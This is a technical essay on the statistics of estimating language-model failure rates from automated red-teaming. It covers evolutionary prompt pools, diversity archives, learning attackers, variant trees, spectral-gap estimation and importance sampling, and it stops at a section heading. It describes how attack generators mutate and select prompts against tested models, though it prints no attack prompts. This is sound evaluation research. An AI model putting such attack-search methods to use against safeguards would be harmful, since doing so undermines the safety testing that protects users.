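Many search programs keep every prompt they have tried and choose which ones to change next. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a current example, which starts with 50 seed prompts. A language model creates new prompts by changing or combining existing ones. The program scores the tested model's responses, adds the new prompts to the pool and sorts similar prompts into groups called species. It normally picks two parents from one random species. If average scores have stopped rising, it picks from the best species instead, and if the top score has not improved for a set number of rounds, it can combine parents from three species. It also retires species that stop improving and discards any generated prompt that it has already evaluated.

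The latest prompt alone is not enough to predict the next one. The evaluator can restore the Markov property by defining the state as the entire pool, with all scores, species, counters and recent averages. The code is fixed, so this state determines the probability of every possible next pool.

But the new chain has no stationary distribution. A stationary distribution would require the pool's size to have the same probabilities before and after each round. Because the pool never shrinks, this is possible only if it never grows. (If prompts have a maximum length, the pool would stop growing once it contained every possible text, but no run will get that far.) Without a stationary distribution, the long-run average that the spectral-gap theorems are about does not exist.

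The observed share of failures may still level off, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a simplified pool has 50 seeds, and the model fails on 5 of them. At each step the program picks any member at random, without regard to scores, and adds a variant that gets the same verdict as its parent. This process is called Pólya's urn. The share of failures converges in every run, but to a different value each time. These values average 10% and have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, about the same as for estimates from 51 independent evaluations. Even a run of a million evaluations is no more accurate than that, because the early steps largely determine the value it converges to.

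Real variants don't always inherit their parent's verdict, so a real pool should do better than this. The evaluator can also cap the pool, for instance by deleting a random old prompt whenever a new one enters. If all counters are bounded too, the state stays bounded and a stationary distribution exists. But there is no known formula for that distribution, and a program that favours high-scoring parents will tend to fill the pool with failures.

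### An archive kept for diversity

An archive for diversity has a fixed number of places, so it can't grow without limit. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a generator with such an archive to test four generations of Google's Gemma models. The archive is a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of two prompt settings and a harm category, and each cell keeps the highest-scoring prompt so far. A run consists of 200 rounds of 50 prompts. If the state is the whole archive, the generator is a Markov chain, because the next batch depends only on the cells' current contents.

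This chain has stationary distributions, but they are not useful for estimating a failure rate. Mitra's judge gives five possible scores, from 0 to 1, and the tested models respond without randomness. If a cell changes only when it receives a higher score, it can change at most five times, including the first time it fills. The archive therefore changes at most 1,440 times and then stays fixed, possibly in different states on different runs.

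Mitra reports the share of archive entries that produce a failure. Each entry is the best of many attempts, so this share can be far above the failure rate of all the prompts the program tried. For illustration, suppose 1% of prompts in every cell cause a failure and each cell gets 35 independent tries, roughly the average for 10,000 prompts. About 30% of cells will then contain a failure at the end. In the experiment, 12% to 34% of archive entries produced a failure, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 11% of unmodified seed prompts.

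The archive also depends on the order of events during the run. For one category and one model, three runs gave 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, which correspond to 1, 25 and 1 failing cells out of the category's 36. An interval based on the 36 cells of a single run would not have shown this spread.

The tested model also helps determine which prompts enter the archive. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other Gemma models, only 1.4% to 7.9% of entries caused a failure. Two models with separate archives have thus faced different prompt distributions, so the gap between their failure rates reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. Mitra's comparison is more convincing because it includes the unmodified seeds, on which Gemma 3 was again the weakest.

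If the two settings and a seed fully determine the prompt, there are only 6 × 6 × 400 = 14,400 possible prompts. An evaluator could sample these independently and estimate the failure rate over all of them to within ±0.02 at 95% confidence with 4,612 evaluations, less than half the number in one run of the archive search.

### An attacker that learns during the run

Some generators use a language model as the attacker and let it improve during the run. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) kept the full history of attempts in the attacker's context. In one run against a classifier, the share of successes rose from 20% in the first batch to 88% in the second half. An average over such a run depends mostly on the run's length and doesn't describe the attacker at either the start or the end.

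Adding the history to the state makes the process a Markov chain, but the history grows with each round, so the argument about pool sizes applies again. A program that keeps only the last ten rounds in context has a bounded state, but nine of those rounds carry over unchanged to the next step, so λ = 1 for the same reason as in the earlier example of prompts with two worked examples. The evaluator would have to bound the pseudo spectral gap instead.

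Other attackers learn by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which changes their weights. The state must then include the weights and everything else the training algorithm stores. If the learning rate follows a schedule, the state also includes a step counter that only goes up, so the chain again has no stationary distribution. With a constant learning rate, a stationary distribution may exist, but an evaluator has no practical way to bound the spectral gap of a chain whose state includes billions of weights.

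The practical solution is to finish training the attacker before measuring the failure rate. The evaluator then freezes the attacker's weights and context and has it write each prompt from the same starting point. Those prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a correction for correlation. Evaluations from the training phase don't count towards the estimate. The result is the failure rate under this attacker's prompts, which may be useful if the evaluator reports it as such.

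### When one prompt has several descendants

Pools and archives usually create several variants of a successful prompt, so the sample forms a tree. Even if every change follows a valid Markov rule, the error bars for a single walk are then too narrow. Rohe gives an exact formula for the variance when the changes are reversible and the first prompt comes from the stationary distribution. In the notation used earlier for a single walk,

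variance of p̂ = Σ aᵢ² G(λᵢ), summed over i = 2, …, N

where G(λ) is the average of λ^D over all pairs of prompts in the sample, each prompt paired with itself included, and D is the number of changes that separate the two in the tree. An evaluator who has recorded the parent of each prompt can compute G for any value of λ.

Prompts in a tree are close together. If each prompt produces two new ones, ten generations contain 1,023 prompts, and no two are more than 18 changes apart. With λ = 0.9 and the sticky walk's rule for changes, every pair of results has a correlation of at least 0.9¹⁸, or 0.15. In a single walk of 1,023 prompts, most pairs are hundreds of steps apart and practically independent. Rohe's formula gives the tree an effective sample size of about 4, compared with about 54 for the single walk.

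The error shrinks at a rate that depends on m, the average number of descendants per prompt. An extra generation multiplies the number of prompts by m, which reduces the independent part of the variance by the same factor. It also moves the most distant prompts two changes further apart, which multiplies their correlation by λ². If λ² is larger than 1/m, the correlation falls more slowly than the independent part and soon accounts for most of the variance. The usual rate of 1/√n therefore holds only if m is below 1/λ², the threshold given earlier. Rohe proves that above this threshold, the standard error shrinks like n to the power log_m λ if failures depend at all on the slowest-changing feature.

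With λ = 0.9 and m = 2, well above the threshold of 1.23, each generation doubles the sample but cuts the standard error by only 10%. Halving the error takes 6.58 generations (0.9^6.58 ≈ 1/2) and therefore about 96 times as many evaluations (2^6.58 ≈ 96), whereas a single walk needs four times as many.

Evaluating only every k-th generation leaves the condition unchanged, because it replaces λ with λᵏ but also gives each evaluated prompt mᵏ evaluated descendants. Following a single line of descent, choosing one variant at random in each generation, helps because that line is an ordinary walk.

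Surveys that recruit through coupons have the same tree structure. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Goel and Salganik drew samples of 500 people from recorded social networks, with an average of 1.5 recruits per person, and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% to 70% of the time. Rohe attributes this failure to the resampling method behind the intervals, which treats the recruits as a single chain. Its intervals therefore shrink like 1/√n even when the real error shrinks more slowly. In Rohe's own simulations, the method's nominal 90% intervals contained the true value as rarely as 10% of the time when the network had strongly separated groups. A method that resampled along the actual tree gave conservative intervals.

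Referral surveys also recruit each person only once, and some generators discard duplicates. Both practices strictly break the Markov property, but this violation seems to matter less. In simulated networks of 10,000 people with m = 2, Rohe found that samples of up to 500 without repeats showed the same kind of threshold as the Markov model, between λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.8. The theoretical value is 0.71.

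Rohe's formula assumes that results don't influence the shape of the tree. Search programs violate this assumption by design. As an illustration, suppose that each failing prompt gets two descendants and each passing prompt gets one, with λ = 0.9 and a true failure rate of 10%. In the long run, about 82% of the prompts in the tree are failures. Widening the interval to account for correlation can't correct this bias.

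### Evidence from software testing

Software testers have faced these questions for longer. A fuzzer randomly changes a program's input to trigger bugs, and many fuzzers keep a pool of inputs that worked well. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) calls the resulting problem adaptive bias, because what later inputs discover depends on how well earlier inputs scored. Böhme borrowed estimators from ecology for quantities such as the probability that the next input reveals something new. In tests on six programs with the fuzzer AFL, totalling 8.2 months of running time, the estimators' bias fell as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging, but they estimate what this fuzzer will find if it continues, not the failure rate over inputs from real users.

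Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, model fuzzing as a Markov chain. The state is the current input, plus the pool and scheduling weights for fuzzers that have them. They repeat whole campaigns independently to measure how much the results vary. In 20 campaigns of 23 hours with the fuzzer AFL++ on the PDF library poppler, the number of distinct bugs ranged from 1 to 13.

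Liu and colleagues' convergence guarantees assume that correlation fades exponentially with the number of steps, which is hard to justify for a pool that keeps growing. To check this assumption, they computed the autocorrelation of the bug signal for 110 combinations of fuzzer and program, and it decayed roughly exponentially in every one. They describe this as a diagnostic and "not a proof". The check is also coarse, because they recorded the signal only every 15 minutes in one set of experiments and every minute in the other, and a fuzzer runs many inputs between recordings.

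Comparing the first and second halves of campaigns gave less reassuring results. For some combinations, the estimated gap shifted by 0.08 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, the share of recorded steps with a bug fell from 39% to 5%. The gap was much steadier for two combinations with adaptive schedulers, shifting by 0.003 and 0.063. Where the behaviour drifts, Liu and colleagues divide the campaign into phases and estimate a gap for each, so there is no single gap for the whole run.

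They exclude language-model fuzzers whose mutation distribution shifts unpredictably over time. A generator with a fixed model version and instruction may avoid this exclusion, but an attacker that learns from its results does not.

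## Whether the spectral gap can be estimated from the run

In those fuzzing campaigns, the gap estimates drifted at least partly because the fuzzers' behaviour changed during the run. Suppose an evaluator instead uses a Metropolis–Hastings walk with a fixed rule and the target as its stationary distribution. The Hoeffding bound still requires an upper limit on λ, which Metropolis–Hastings doesn't provide. The evaluator could try to estimate λ from the thousands of transitions in a long run.

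If this worked, the evaluator could bound λ by counting transitions, without querying the tested model. The evaluator could also use the same run to estimate the failure rate. If the limit on λ and the Hoeffding bound each hold with 97.5% probability, both hold with at least 95% probability.

### From transition counts to an eigenvalue

The estimator of Hsu and colleagues works on a reversible chain over a known list of d prompts.

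1. Count how often the walk goes from prompt i to prompt j, and divide by the total number of transitions. Also record π̂(i), the share of visits to each prompt.
2. Divide each entry (i, j) by √(π̂(i)π̂(j)), then replace entries (i, j) and (j, i) with their average.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of this matrix. The top one is close to 1, and the largest absolute value among the others is the estimate of λ.
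4. Repeat the first three steps on every second prompt of the walk, then every fourth, every eighth and so on, until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31. Convert that estimate back to a gap for single steps.

For example, a walk over two prompts might make 1,000 transitions, of which 450 go from A to A, 450 from B to B, and 50 in each direction between them. Each prompt has half the visits, so the matrix after step 2 has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, so the estimated gap is 0.2.

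The scaling in step 2 preserves the eigenvalues of the transition matrix and, for a reversible chain, makes the true matrix symmetric. The averaging therefore can't increase the error. Symmetry also ensures that no eigenvalue shifts by more than the size of the error matrix.

Step 4 comes from *Estimating the Spectral Gap of a Reversible Markov Chain* (Levin and Peres, 2016). Suppose the true gap is 0.001. An estimate with an error of ±0.01 is then useless. If the evaluator keeps only every 512th prompt, the gap of the thinned chain is 0.401. The error remains about ±0.01 because the thinned walk has fewer transitions but each depends less on the last. An estimate between 0.391 and 0.411 converts back to a single-step gap between 0.00097 and 0.00103.

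With this step, the estimate has a relative error of at most ε, with high probability, once the walk has about

1/(π_min × gap × ε²)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here π_min is the stationary probability of the rarest prompt. Without thinning, the guarantee for a fixed relative accuracy requires a length of order 1/(π_min × gap³), which is 100 times as long for a gap of 0.1. Levin and Peres remark that a shorter walk is not guaranteed to produce a sensible estimate.

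The chain must also be finite, reversible and governed by a fixed rule. Without reversibility, as Hsu and colleagues explain in the 2015 version of their paper, a small error in a non-symmetric matrix can move its eigenvalues by much more than the error itself. A confidence interval based on the general theorem therefore shrinks only like n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of steps and d the number of prompts. With ten prompts, halving the interval's width would take about a million times as many steps.

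*Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) avoids the problem by estimating Paulin's pseudo spectral gap from symmetric matrices. The required run length has the same form, with the pseudo gap in place of the gap. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) puts such an estimate and its confidence interval into a bound derived from Paulin's Bernstein inequality, as an evaluator would want to do. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) estimates the mixing time directly, without eigenvalues. None of these methods removes the dependence on the number of prompts.

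### An interval from the data alone

The guarantee above is circular for an evaluator who needs a proved bound, because checking that the walk is long enough requires knowing the gap and π_min. As Hsu and colleagues point out, the error terms grow as either quantity approaches zero, so this estimate alone cannot rule out a gap close to zero.

A second procedure solves this by computing an interval from the run without using any unknown quantity. Each time the walk visits prompt i, its next move is an independent draw from the same distribution, however slowly the whole chain mixes. The accuracy of the estimated transition probabilities out of i therefore depends only on the number of visits to i. The procedure puts an error margin around every estimated transition probability and computes how much errors within these margins could change the stationary distribution and the eigenvalues. This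 gives intervals for the gap and for every prompt's stationary probability, all valid together at the chosen confidence level.

The evaluator can also use the procedure to decide when to stop. They run it after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on steps, with a smaller error allowance each time, and stop the walk when the intervals are narrow enough.

The interval is valid for every finite reversible chain, but each prompt's margin has the number of visits to that prompt in its denominator. If the walk has missed even one prompt on the list, the margin for that prompt is infinite and the interval excludes no value of the gap. Removing unvisited prompts from the list makes the interval finite, but it then no longer applies to the real chain.

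The interval stays wide long after the walk has visited every prompt. For a uniform pool of 10,000 prompts with a gap of 0.1, the 95% margin for a single transition probability is at least about 60/N after N visits to the prompt it starts from, even if the walk has never made that transition. There are 10⁸ possible transitions, and the half-width of the gap's interval is at least the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 600,000/N. It falls below 0.1 only after six million visits to each prompt, which takes 60 billion steps. Hsu and colleagues describe how to narrow the interval further, but their method needs positive lower limits on the gap and on π_min, which this algorithm has to supply first. Wolfer and Kontorovich also give narrower intervals.

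### No estimator can avoid visiting the prompts

Better algorithms can improve these constants, but Hsu and colleagues prove that every estimator needs a walk of order

d log d / gap

steps on some chains with d states, even when the stationary distribution is nearly uniform.

The proof compares a chain with slightly altered copies. In the original, the walk leaves every prompt with the same probability and moves to another prompt at random. In each copy, the walk is about half as likely to leave one of the prompts, which halves the gap. Until the walk reaches that prompt, nothing distinguishes the copy from the original. Since any prompt could be the altered one, the walk has to visit them all to tell the original from the copies, and the last few take especially long to find.

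For the pool of 10,000 prompts with a gap of 0.1, the expression gives about 921,000, so the evaluator should expect to need on the order of a million steps. The minimum guaranteed by the constants in the proof is smaller, about 163,000 steps. In any shorter run, every estimator has at least a 25% chance of an error of 0.05 or more on some chain with a gap between 0.1 and 0.2. Testing the entire pool takes only 10,000 evaluations and, if verdicts are fixed, gives the pool's failure rate exactly. At the earlier illustrative prices, a million changes cost $2,000 and evaluating the pool costs $500. The owner of a pool can also compute λ from the transition matrix without running the walk.

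Estimating the spectral gap from the run is not feasible with free text, because there are too many possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Even if the walk could reach only one in 10⁷⁰ of them, that would leave 10²⁴.

Connolly, Herbert and Sorci (2026) restate the lower bound in *Quasi-optimal quantum Markov chain spectral gap estimation* and point out that a chain's mixing time may grow only with the logarithm of the number of states, while the time needed to estimate how fast it mixes grows at least in proportion to the number of states. So a prompt walk may mix within a few hundred steps and still have far too many states for anyone to confirm this by watching it. They propose a quantum algorithm with an almost quadratic advantage, but for 10⁹⁴ states the time needed would still include a factor of roughly 10⁴⁷.

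These lower bounds apply to an evaluator who knows only that the chain is reversible and has d states. An evaluator who knows more may be able to prove a bound on the gap, but that extra knowledge must come from outside the run.

### What autocorrelation can prove

A common shortcut is to track a few features of the prompts, such as their length, topic or position in an embedding space, and see how quickly the autocorrelation fades. In the earlier eigenvalue decomposition, with aᵢ² now the part of a feature's variance that belongs to λᵢ, the correlation between neighbouring values of the feature is

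ρ₁ = Σ aᵢ²λᵢ / Σ aᵢ², summed over i = 2, …, d

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues other than 1, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For a reversible chain, therefore,

gap ≤ 1 − ρ₁

If the topic of the prompts has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99, the gap is at most 0.01, apart from sampling error in the measured correlation. But if every measured feature has an autocorrelation of 0.2, the gap can still be anywhere from near zero to 0.8, because some unmeasured feature may change far more slowly.

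Longer lags give a tighter bound in the same direction. With nonnegative eigenvalues, the lag-k autocorrelation is at most λᵏ, so its k-th root is at most λ. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.5 for tone and 0.99 for topic, suppose topic accounts for 10% of a feature's variance.

| Lag k | Autocorrelation | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.118 |
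| 100 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The limit falls towards the true gap of 0.01 as the lag grows, but at long lags the evaluator has to distinguish a correlation of a few hundredths from noise. If the feature didn't depend on topic, the evaluator couldn't detect the slow eigenvalue from it at any lag.

The variance of an average along the walk gives the same kind of evidence. Correlation multiplies this variance by at most the penalty τ = 2/gap − 1, so a measured factor of 19 would imply a gap of at most 0.1, while a factor of 1 would be compatible with any gap.

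The pass/fail verdicts are a poor feature for estimating the spectral gap. Randomness in the model's responses lowers their autocorrelation, and if the run has no failures, their autocorrelation is undefined.

### Grouping prompts hides slow movement

If there are too many prompts to count individually, an evaluator might sort them into clusters and estimate the gap from transitions between clusters. This estimate is also biased upward. The cluster matrix can only represent features that have one value throughout each cluster. Its second eigenvalue is the largest autocorrelation among those features, while λ is the largest among all features. So even with unlimited data, the clustered gap is at least as large as the true one. Geng and colleagues merged all rarely seen sentences into one state, so the gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 that they fitted to rewriting chains may be too high.

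*Making mean-estimation more efficient using an MCMC trace variance approach* (Cousins, Haddadan and Upfal, 2020) uses an example in which the bias is easy to calculate. A walk moves around a cycle of n positions. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves one position left or right. For n = 1,000, the true gap is about 0.00001. If the evaluator groups the positions into even and odd, the walk switches groups with probability 1/2 at each step, so the sequence of groups looks exactly like independent coin tosses, with a gap of 1.

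Splitting the cycle into two halves is a much better choice, because a slow walk takes a long time to get from one half to the other. The walk can cross only at the two boundaries, which it does once in 1,000 steps on average, so the clustered gap is 0.002. This is still about 200 times the true gap, because the clusters don't record how far the walk is from a boundary.

Adding more features or finer clusters can reduce the overestimate, but may still miss the slow feature. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that for a random function on a cycle of 2d positions, the function-specific mixing time is with high probability at most of order d times a few logarithms at a fixed accuracy, whereas the chain itself needs on the order of d² steps to mix. This helps the accuracy of an average, but an evaluator who checks a handful of arbitrary features will usually conclude that the chain mixes faster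 than it does.

### A region the walk has not found

The most dangerous case for a safety test is a slow feature that coincides with failure. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in one region, such as prompts in a language the generator rarely switches to, and nowhere else. The region makes up 1% of the target distribution, so the failure rate is 1%. When the walk is outside the region, it enters with probability 10⁻⁶ per step.

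A walk of 100,000 steps whose first prompt is drawn from the target distribution starts outside the region with probability 0.99 and, if it does, stays outside with probability about 0.905. It therefore misses the region about 90% of the time. In those runs, if the walk mixes quickly over the rest of the space, the evaluator will estimate a large gap, for example 0.1, from every embedding, topic and cluster they examine.

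The true gap is at most 10⁻⁴. In the long run, a reversible walk leaves the region as often as it enters. The region holds 1% of the distribution, and the walk enters it from outside with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, so the probability of leaving it is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ per step. A feature that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 minus the sum of these two probabilities, or 0.9999. The evaluator could detect the small gap by applying the autocorrelation limit to this feature, but if the walk never enters the region, the feature is always 0 and the run can't be used to estimate its autocorrelation.

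With an assumed λ of 0.9 and no failures in 100,000 evaluations, the formula 3/((1 − λ)n) gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. The true rate is 33 times as high, and this supposed 95% confidence limit is wrong at least 90% of the time on this chain. With λ = 0.9999, the same formula gives a limit of 30%, which is above the true rate but too high to be of much use.

Running several walks and checking that they agree doesn't help much. Ten walks of 100,000 steps, all from hand-picked seeds outside the region, would still all miss it 37% of the time. Seeds drawn independently from the target distribution work better because each has a 1% chance of starting inside the region. With 299 of them, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of finding the region, but only because one of the seeds is likely to be in it, so evaluating the seeds without running any walks would be enough.

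Hsu and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that some chains require at least on the order of 1/π_min steps. They construct two two-state chains that differ only in how often the chain stays in the rare state. A path that never reaches this state gives no information about which chain produced it. The data-only interval handles the region correctly, because the region's unvisited prompts leave the interval unbounded.

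### Averaging over starting points

The ordinary mixing time depends on the worst starting point. In *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, Wolfer and Alquier (2024) propose a quantity that is easier to estimate. The average-mixing time is the number of steps after which the distance from the stationary distribution, averaged over starting points weighted by their stationary probability, falls to a threshold ξ. It can be estimated even on some infinite state spaces, and Wolfer and Alquier use it to prove an error bound for averages.

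However, the weighting can hide the region in the example. A walk that has mixed everywhere except across the region's border is at distance 0.01 from the stationary distribution if it started outside, and at distance 0.99 if it started inside. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. At a threshold of 0.05, the chain would count as mixed even though a typical walk has never reached a failure.

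A much smaller threshold solves this problem, and the main form of the error bound uses one. For a margin of ε = 0.02 and an error probability of δ = 5%, the threshold is ξ = δε²/(64 ln(4/δ)), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The walk length that guarantees an estimate of the average-mixing time grows with 1/ξ², which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ here. A simplified form of the bound works with a threshold near 0.02, but the evaluator must then assume how the dependence decays after that point.

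*On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) shows that better estimators would help little with this. One of its lower bounds grows with the worst-case mixing time divided by the square of ξ times the relative accuracy. Another, for a fixed threshold and very fine accuracy, grows with the mixing time multiplied by the effective number of state pairs, up to a logarithmic factor. For the paper's hard chains on D states, this number is close to D², or 10⁸ for 10,000 states. The average-mixing time is easier to estimate when a few states are extremely rare, but a uniform pool has no such states.

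### Analysing the program instead of the run

Besides the run, an evaluator has the generator's code, which in principle determines the gap. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, study whether any efficient method can use this information. They represent a chain as a Boolean circuit that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state. The method has to distinguish chains that are close to their stationary distribution after t steps from chains that are still far from it after ct steps, for some constant c. Any answer is allowed for chains in between.

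Deciding whether a chain is close to stationary by step t is hard even given a correct upper bound on the mixing time, which may be much larger than t. If the chain must be close to stationary from every starting point, the task is coNP-hard, so a fast method would also solve problems such as proving that a logical formula has no solution. From one given starting point, the task is hard for statistical zero knowledge, a class that includes deciding whether two programs produce similar or very different distributions. Computer scientists believe that neither kind of problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. If the mixing time can be exponentially long and no bound is supplied, the task is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

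To rule out a slow region in the chain, an evaluator may have to prove that a logic puzzle has no solution. Suppose the generator checks whether the current text encodes a solution to a certain puzzle and, if it does, almost always keeps that text. The chain then has a slow region exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The results cover every diagnostic, including those that combine the code with simulated runs. However, they concern the hardest programs, and a particular generator may be simple enough to analyse. A language model that rewrites prompts is unlikely to be that simple, since its transition rule depends on billions of weights.

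The evaluator can also start the generator from any chosen prompt as often as needed. Hsu and colleagues note that with this kind of access, the mixing time can be tested efficiently. But the efficiency is relative to the number of states, so this helps with a pool of prompts but not with free text.

### When a loose bound is enough

Cousins and colleagues conclude from the lower bounds that an efficient estimate seems to require some upper limit on the mixing time, even a loose one. Their algorithm, DynaMITE, reduces the extra sampling that a loose limit requires. The evaluator supplies a number T at least as large as the relaxation time, 1/gap, and the algorithm learns from the run how much correlation affects the measured quantity.

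DynaMITE runs two independent copies of a lazy chain (one that stays put at least half the time), divides each into blocks of T steps, and averages the results in each block. Half the mean squared difference between matching block averages from the two copies is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a block average. The algorithm then uses a Bernstein bound to check whether the overall average is accurate enough. If it isn't, the algorithm continues the walks and checks again later.

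Up to constants and logarithms, the number of steps for a margin of ε is

T/ε + V/ε²

where V is the long-run variance of the results, with the effect of correlation included. A Hoeffding bound based on the same limit requires on the order of T/ε² steps. Take a failure rate of 10%, a true λ of 0.9 and a margin of 0.02, and suppose the evaluator can prove only T = 1,000 when the true relaxation time is 10. For the sticky walk, V is 19 × 0.09 = 1.71. The two terms are then 50,000 and about 4,300, compared with 2.5 million for Hoeffding. These figures show how the methods scale and are not sample sizes, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified.

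The limit T still has to be correct. In the hidden-region example, the relaxation time is at least 10,000. If T is set to 1,000, a walk that never enters the region has zero block variance, and DynaMITE would stop early and estimate no failures. With a correct T of 10,000 or more, the first term makes it run longer even though no block has shown any variation.

### Assumptions that supply a lower bound

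A proof that the gap is large has to use a property of the generator that holds at every prompt, including those the walk hasn't visited. One such property is a minorization condition, which requires that, whatever the current prompt, the next one is drawn from the same fixed distribution with probability at least r. A walk with restarts satisfies this condition by design.

On unbounded spaces, where prompts can have any length, the evaluator can combine a minorization condition on a limited set of prompts with a drift condition, which requires the walk to tend back towards that set from everywhere else. Wolfer and Alquier give examples from chains that move up or down by one, which can represent the length of a prompt. If the walk removes a word with probability 0.3, adds one with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps the length, deviations in length shrink by a factor of about 0.99 per step.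 But if the target gives length n a probability that falls only like 1/n², a walk of this type may have no spectral gap. A heavy tail of long prompts can therefore invalidate the Hoeffding bound even if the wording mixes quickly. The evaluator needs to control the length in such a walk and also prove that the wording mixes.

Rigid templates are more promising. Cousins and colleagues cite Jerrum's theorem on colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour. A walk that repeatedly picks a vertex and redraws its colour mixes rapidly if the number of colours is more than twice the largest number of neighbours any vertex has.

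Some prompts have this structure. For example, each prompt might describe a timetable with 40 meetings in 10 time slots and ask a question about it. Each meeting shares participants with four others, so it can't be at the same time as any of them. The target distribution is uniform over all timetables without clashes. At each step, the walk picks a meeting at random and moves it to a random slot that causes no clash, possibly its current one.

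We can bound the spectral gap by considering two copies of the walk whose timetables differ only in the time of one meeting, with both copies redrawing the same meeting at each step.

1. With probability 1/40, they redraw the meeting that differs. Its permitted slots are the same in both copies, so they can choose the same slot and become identical.
2. With probability 4/40, they redraw one of the four meetings that could clash with it. At least six slots are free in each copy, and the two sets of free slots differ by at most one slot on each side. The copies can choose so that they disagree with probability at most 1/6.
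3. Otherwise, they make the same choice and the number of differences stays at one.

If two timetables differ in one meeting, the expected number of differences after a step is at most 1 − 1/40 + (4/40)(1/6) = 1 − 1/120. Differences in more than one meeting shrink at least as fast, because a chain of single changes connects any two timetables (through timetables with clashes if necessary). Each step therefore multiplies any deviation by at most 1 − 1/120, so the spectral gap is at least 1/120, whatever the tested model does.

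The correlation penalty is at most 239, and thinning reduces it. If the evaluator uses every 360th timetable, about 5,100 evaluations give a margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence, and the walk takes 1.8 million steps. Only about one random timetable in 4,600 is free of clashes. The evaluator can still draw the first prompt by trial and error, but collecting all 4,612 independent prompts that way would take about 21 million attempts.

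## Steering the walk toward rare failures and correcting for it

If a model failed on only one timetable in 10,000, a run of 5,100 evaluations would probably contain no failures, whether the timetables came from a walk or from independent draws. For failures this rare, a walk can need far fewer evaluations than independent prompts, but only if it samples from a distribution tilted towards failures instead of from the target distribution. The evaluator then corrects for the tilt by weighting each result. This method is called importance sampling.

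### The weighted average

Let q be the tilted distribution and w(x) = π(x)/q(x) the weight of prompt x. Then

p = Σ π(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) w(x) f(x)

so the failure rate is the average of w(x)f(x) under q. The evaluator runs a walk with stationary distribution q, multiplies each verdict by the weight of its prompt and takes the ordinary average. A failure on a prompt that the walk visits 500 times too often counts as 1/500 of a failure. For this to be correct, q must give positive probability to every prompt on which the model can fail.

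A common way to build q is to multiply the target probability by a factor t(x) that increases with some score:

q(x) = π(x) t(x) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody usually knows it. The Metropolis–Hastings rule doesn't need Z, but the weight, Z/t(x), does. The evaluator can estimate Z from the same run, because the average of 1/t(x) under q is 1/Z. With yᵢ as the verdict on prompt xᵢ, the estimate becomes

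p̂ = Σ yᵢ/t(xᵢ) ÷ Σ 1/t(xᵢ)

An unknown constant in π also cancels. But the ratio has a small bias in short runs, and a bound based on the spectral gap has to cover the numerator and the denominator separately.

### A failure rate of one in ten thousand

Suppose the model fails at a rate of 10% inside a region that holds 0.1% of the target distribution, and never fails outside it. Its overall failure rate p is then 0.0001, and the evaluator wants a standard error of 30% of p.

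If prompts are drawn independently from the target distribution, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), which equals 9,999p² when p is 1 in 10,000. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to 0.3p therefore takes 9,999/0.3², or about 111,000, evaluations.

Suppose a tilted sampler instead spends half its time in the region, without changing the relative probabilities of the prompts there. Each prompt in the region then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. One evaluation in twenty is a failure and counts as 0.002, so the average is again 0.0001. The mean square is 0.05 × 0.002², or 20p², so the variance is 19p². If the draws are independent, 19/0.09, or about 211 evaluations, are enough.

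A walk with λ = 0.9 multiplies this by a correlation penalty of up to 19, giving about 4,000 evaluations, which is still 28 times fewer than independent prompts require. The advantage disappears when the penalty reaches 526, at λ = 0.996. The saving comes entirely from the tilt, and a smaller gap leaves less of it.

A confidence interval with proven coverage requires more evaluations than one based on a standard error. The last column below uses the Bernstein bound of Jiang and colleagues, calculated with the true variance.

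| Design | Standard error of 30% | Margin of ±30% at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts from the target | 111,000 | 902,000 |
| Independent prompts from the tilted distribution | 211 | 1,700 |
| Tilted walk, λ = 0.9 | 4,000 | 53,000 |

If Z is unknown, the walk also has to measure the region's size relative to everything else. When the walk spends half its time in the region, this raises the number of independent evaluations needed from 211 to 244. When it spends 99% of its time there, the number rises from 101 to about 1,220, because the walk visits too few ordinary prompts. In this example, the best share of time to spend in the region when Z is unknown is about 76%.

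### Failures where the tilt does not look

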